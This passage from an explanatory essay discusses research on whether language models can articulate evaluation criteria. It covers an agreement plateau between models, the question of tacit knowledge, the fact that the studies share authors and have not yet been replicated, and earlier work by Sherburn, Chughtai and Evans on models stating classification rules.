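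The high figures also come almost entirely from trained coders working from a codebook. The codebook therefore worked for these coders, although they may also have relied on training and shared background that it didn't contain. Untrained people agreed much less about some of the same concepts, so the audience seems to matter among people as well as between people and models. In Cho and colleagues' tutoring experiment, the speaker was a model and the listeners were people, and a limit measured between two models may not apply to that combination either.

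### What kind of limit this is

The plateau supports at most the middle claim. It shows that these models, with these definitions and texts, stopped getting closer to agreement on some criteria. It doesn't show that nobody could state the criteria completely, as the strong claim requires. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that tacitness would mean no finite message closes the gap, and that "nothing here tests that directly".

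The study also can't cover knowledge that nobody has tried to state, because its criteria come from published rubrics, style guides and community guidelines. A language model condensed these into names and short descriptions, but somebody had already put at least part of each criterion into words. A senior editor's unspoken reason for preferring one draft would not be on the list. Even if future models could communicate all 1,270 criteria perfectly, the criteria might still leave out much of what people respond to.

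Spangher and colleagues look for that missing part in their preference study, but the two studies do not independently confirm each other, because they have the same first author and both draw on Collins to explain their results. Four of the five researchers who ran the test of articulation limits also produced the collection of criteria it uses. No other group appears to have replicated the test by early December 2026.

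Earlier research gives firmer evidence of improvement, though on much easier material. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) taught models to classify texts according to simple rules and then asked them to state the rules. The researchers had chosen the rules themselves, so they could check the answers. GPT-3 completely failed to state seven of ten rules, even after extra training on correct explanations. GPT-4 did much better, putting into words rules that GPT-3 could use but not state.

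A receiver may also fail because the labelled texts fit more than one rule. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) raises this objection to earlier tests in which models classified new examples correctly without finding the general rule, and it uses sets of examples that fit only the intended concept. Spangher and colleagues have not yet tried this with their 65 criteria, for example by choosing pairs of texts that separate parody from ordinary imitation. They also have not told the models whose point of view to take, which matters for a criterion such as whether a comic insult goes too far. If adding "in the opinion of the comedian's regular audience" to the definition raised agreement, the lower agreement before would have been due to the missing phrase.
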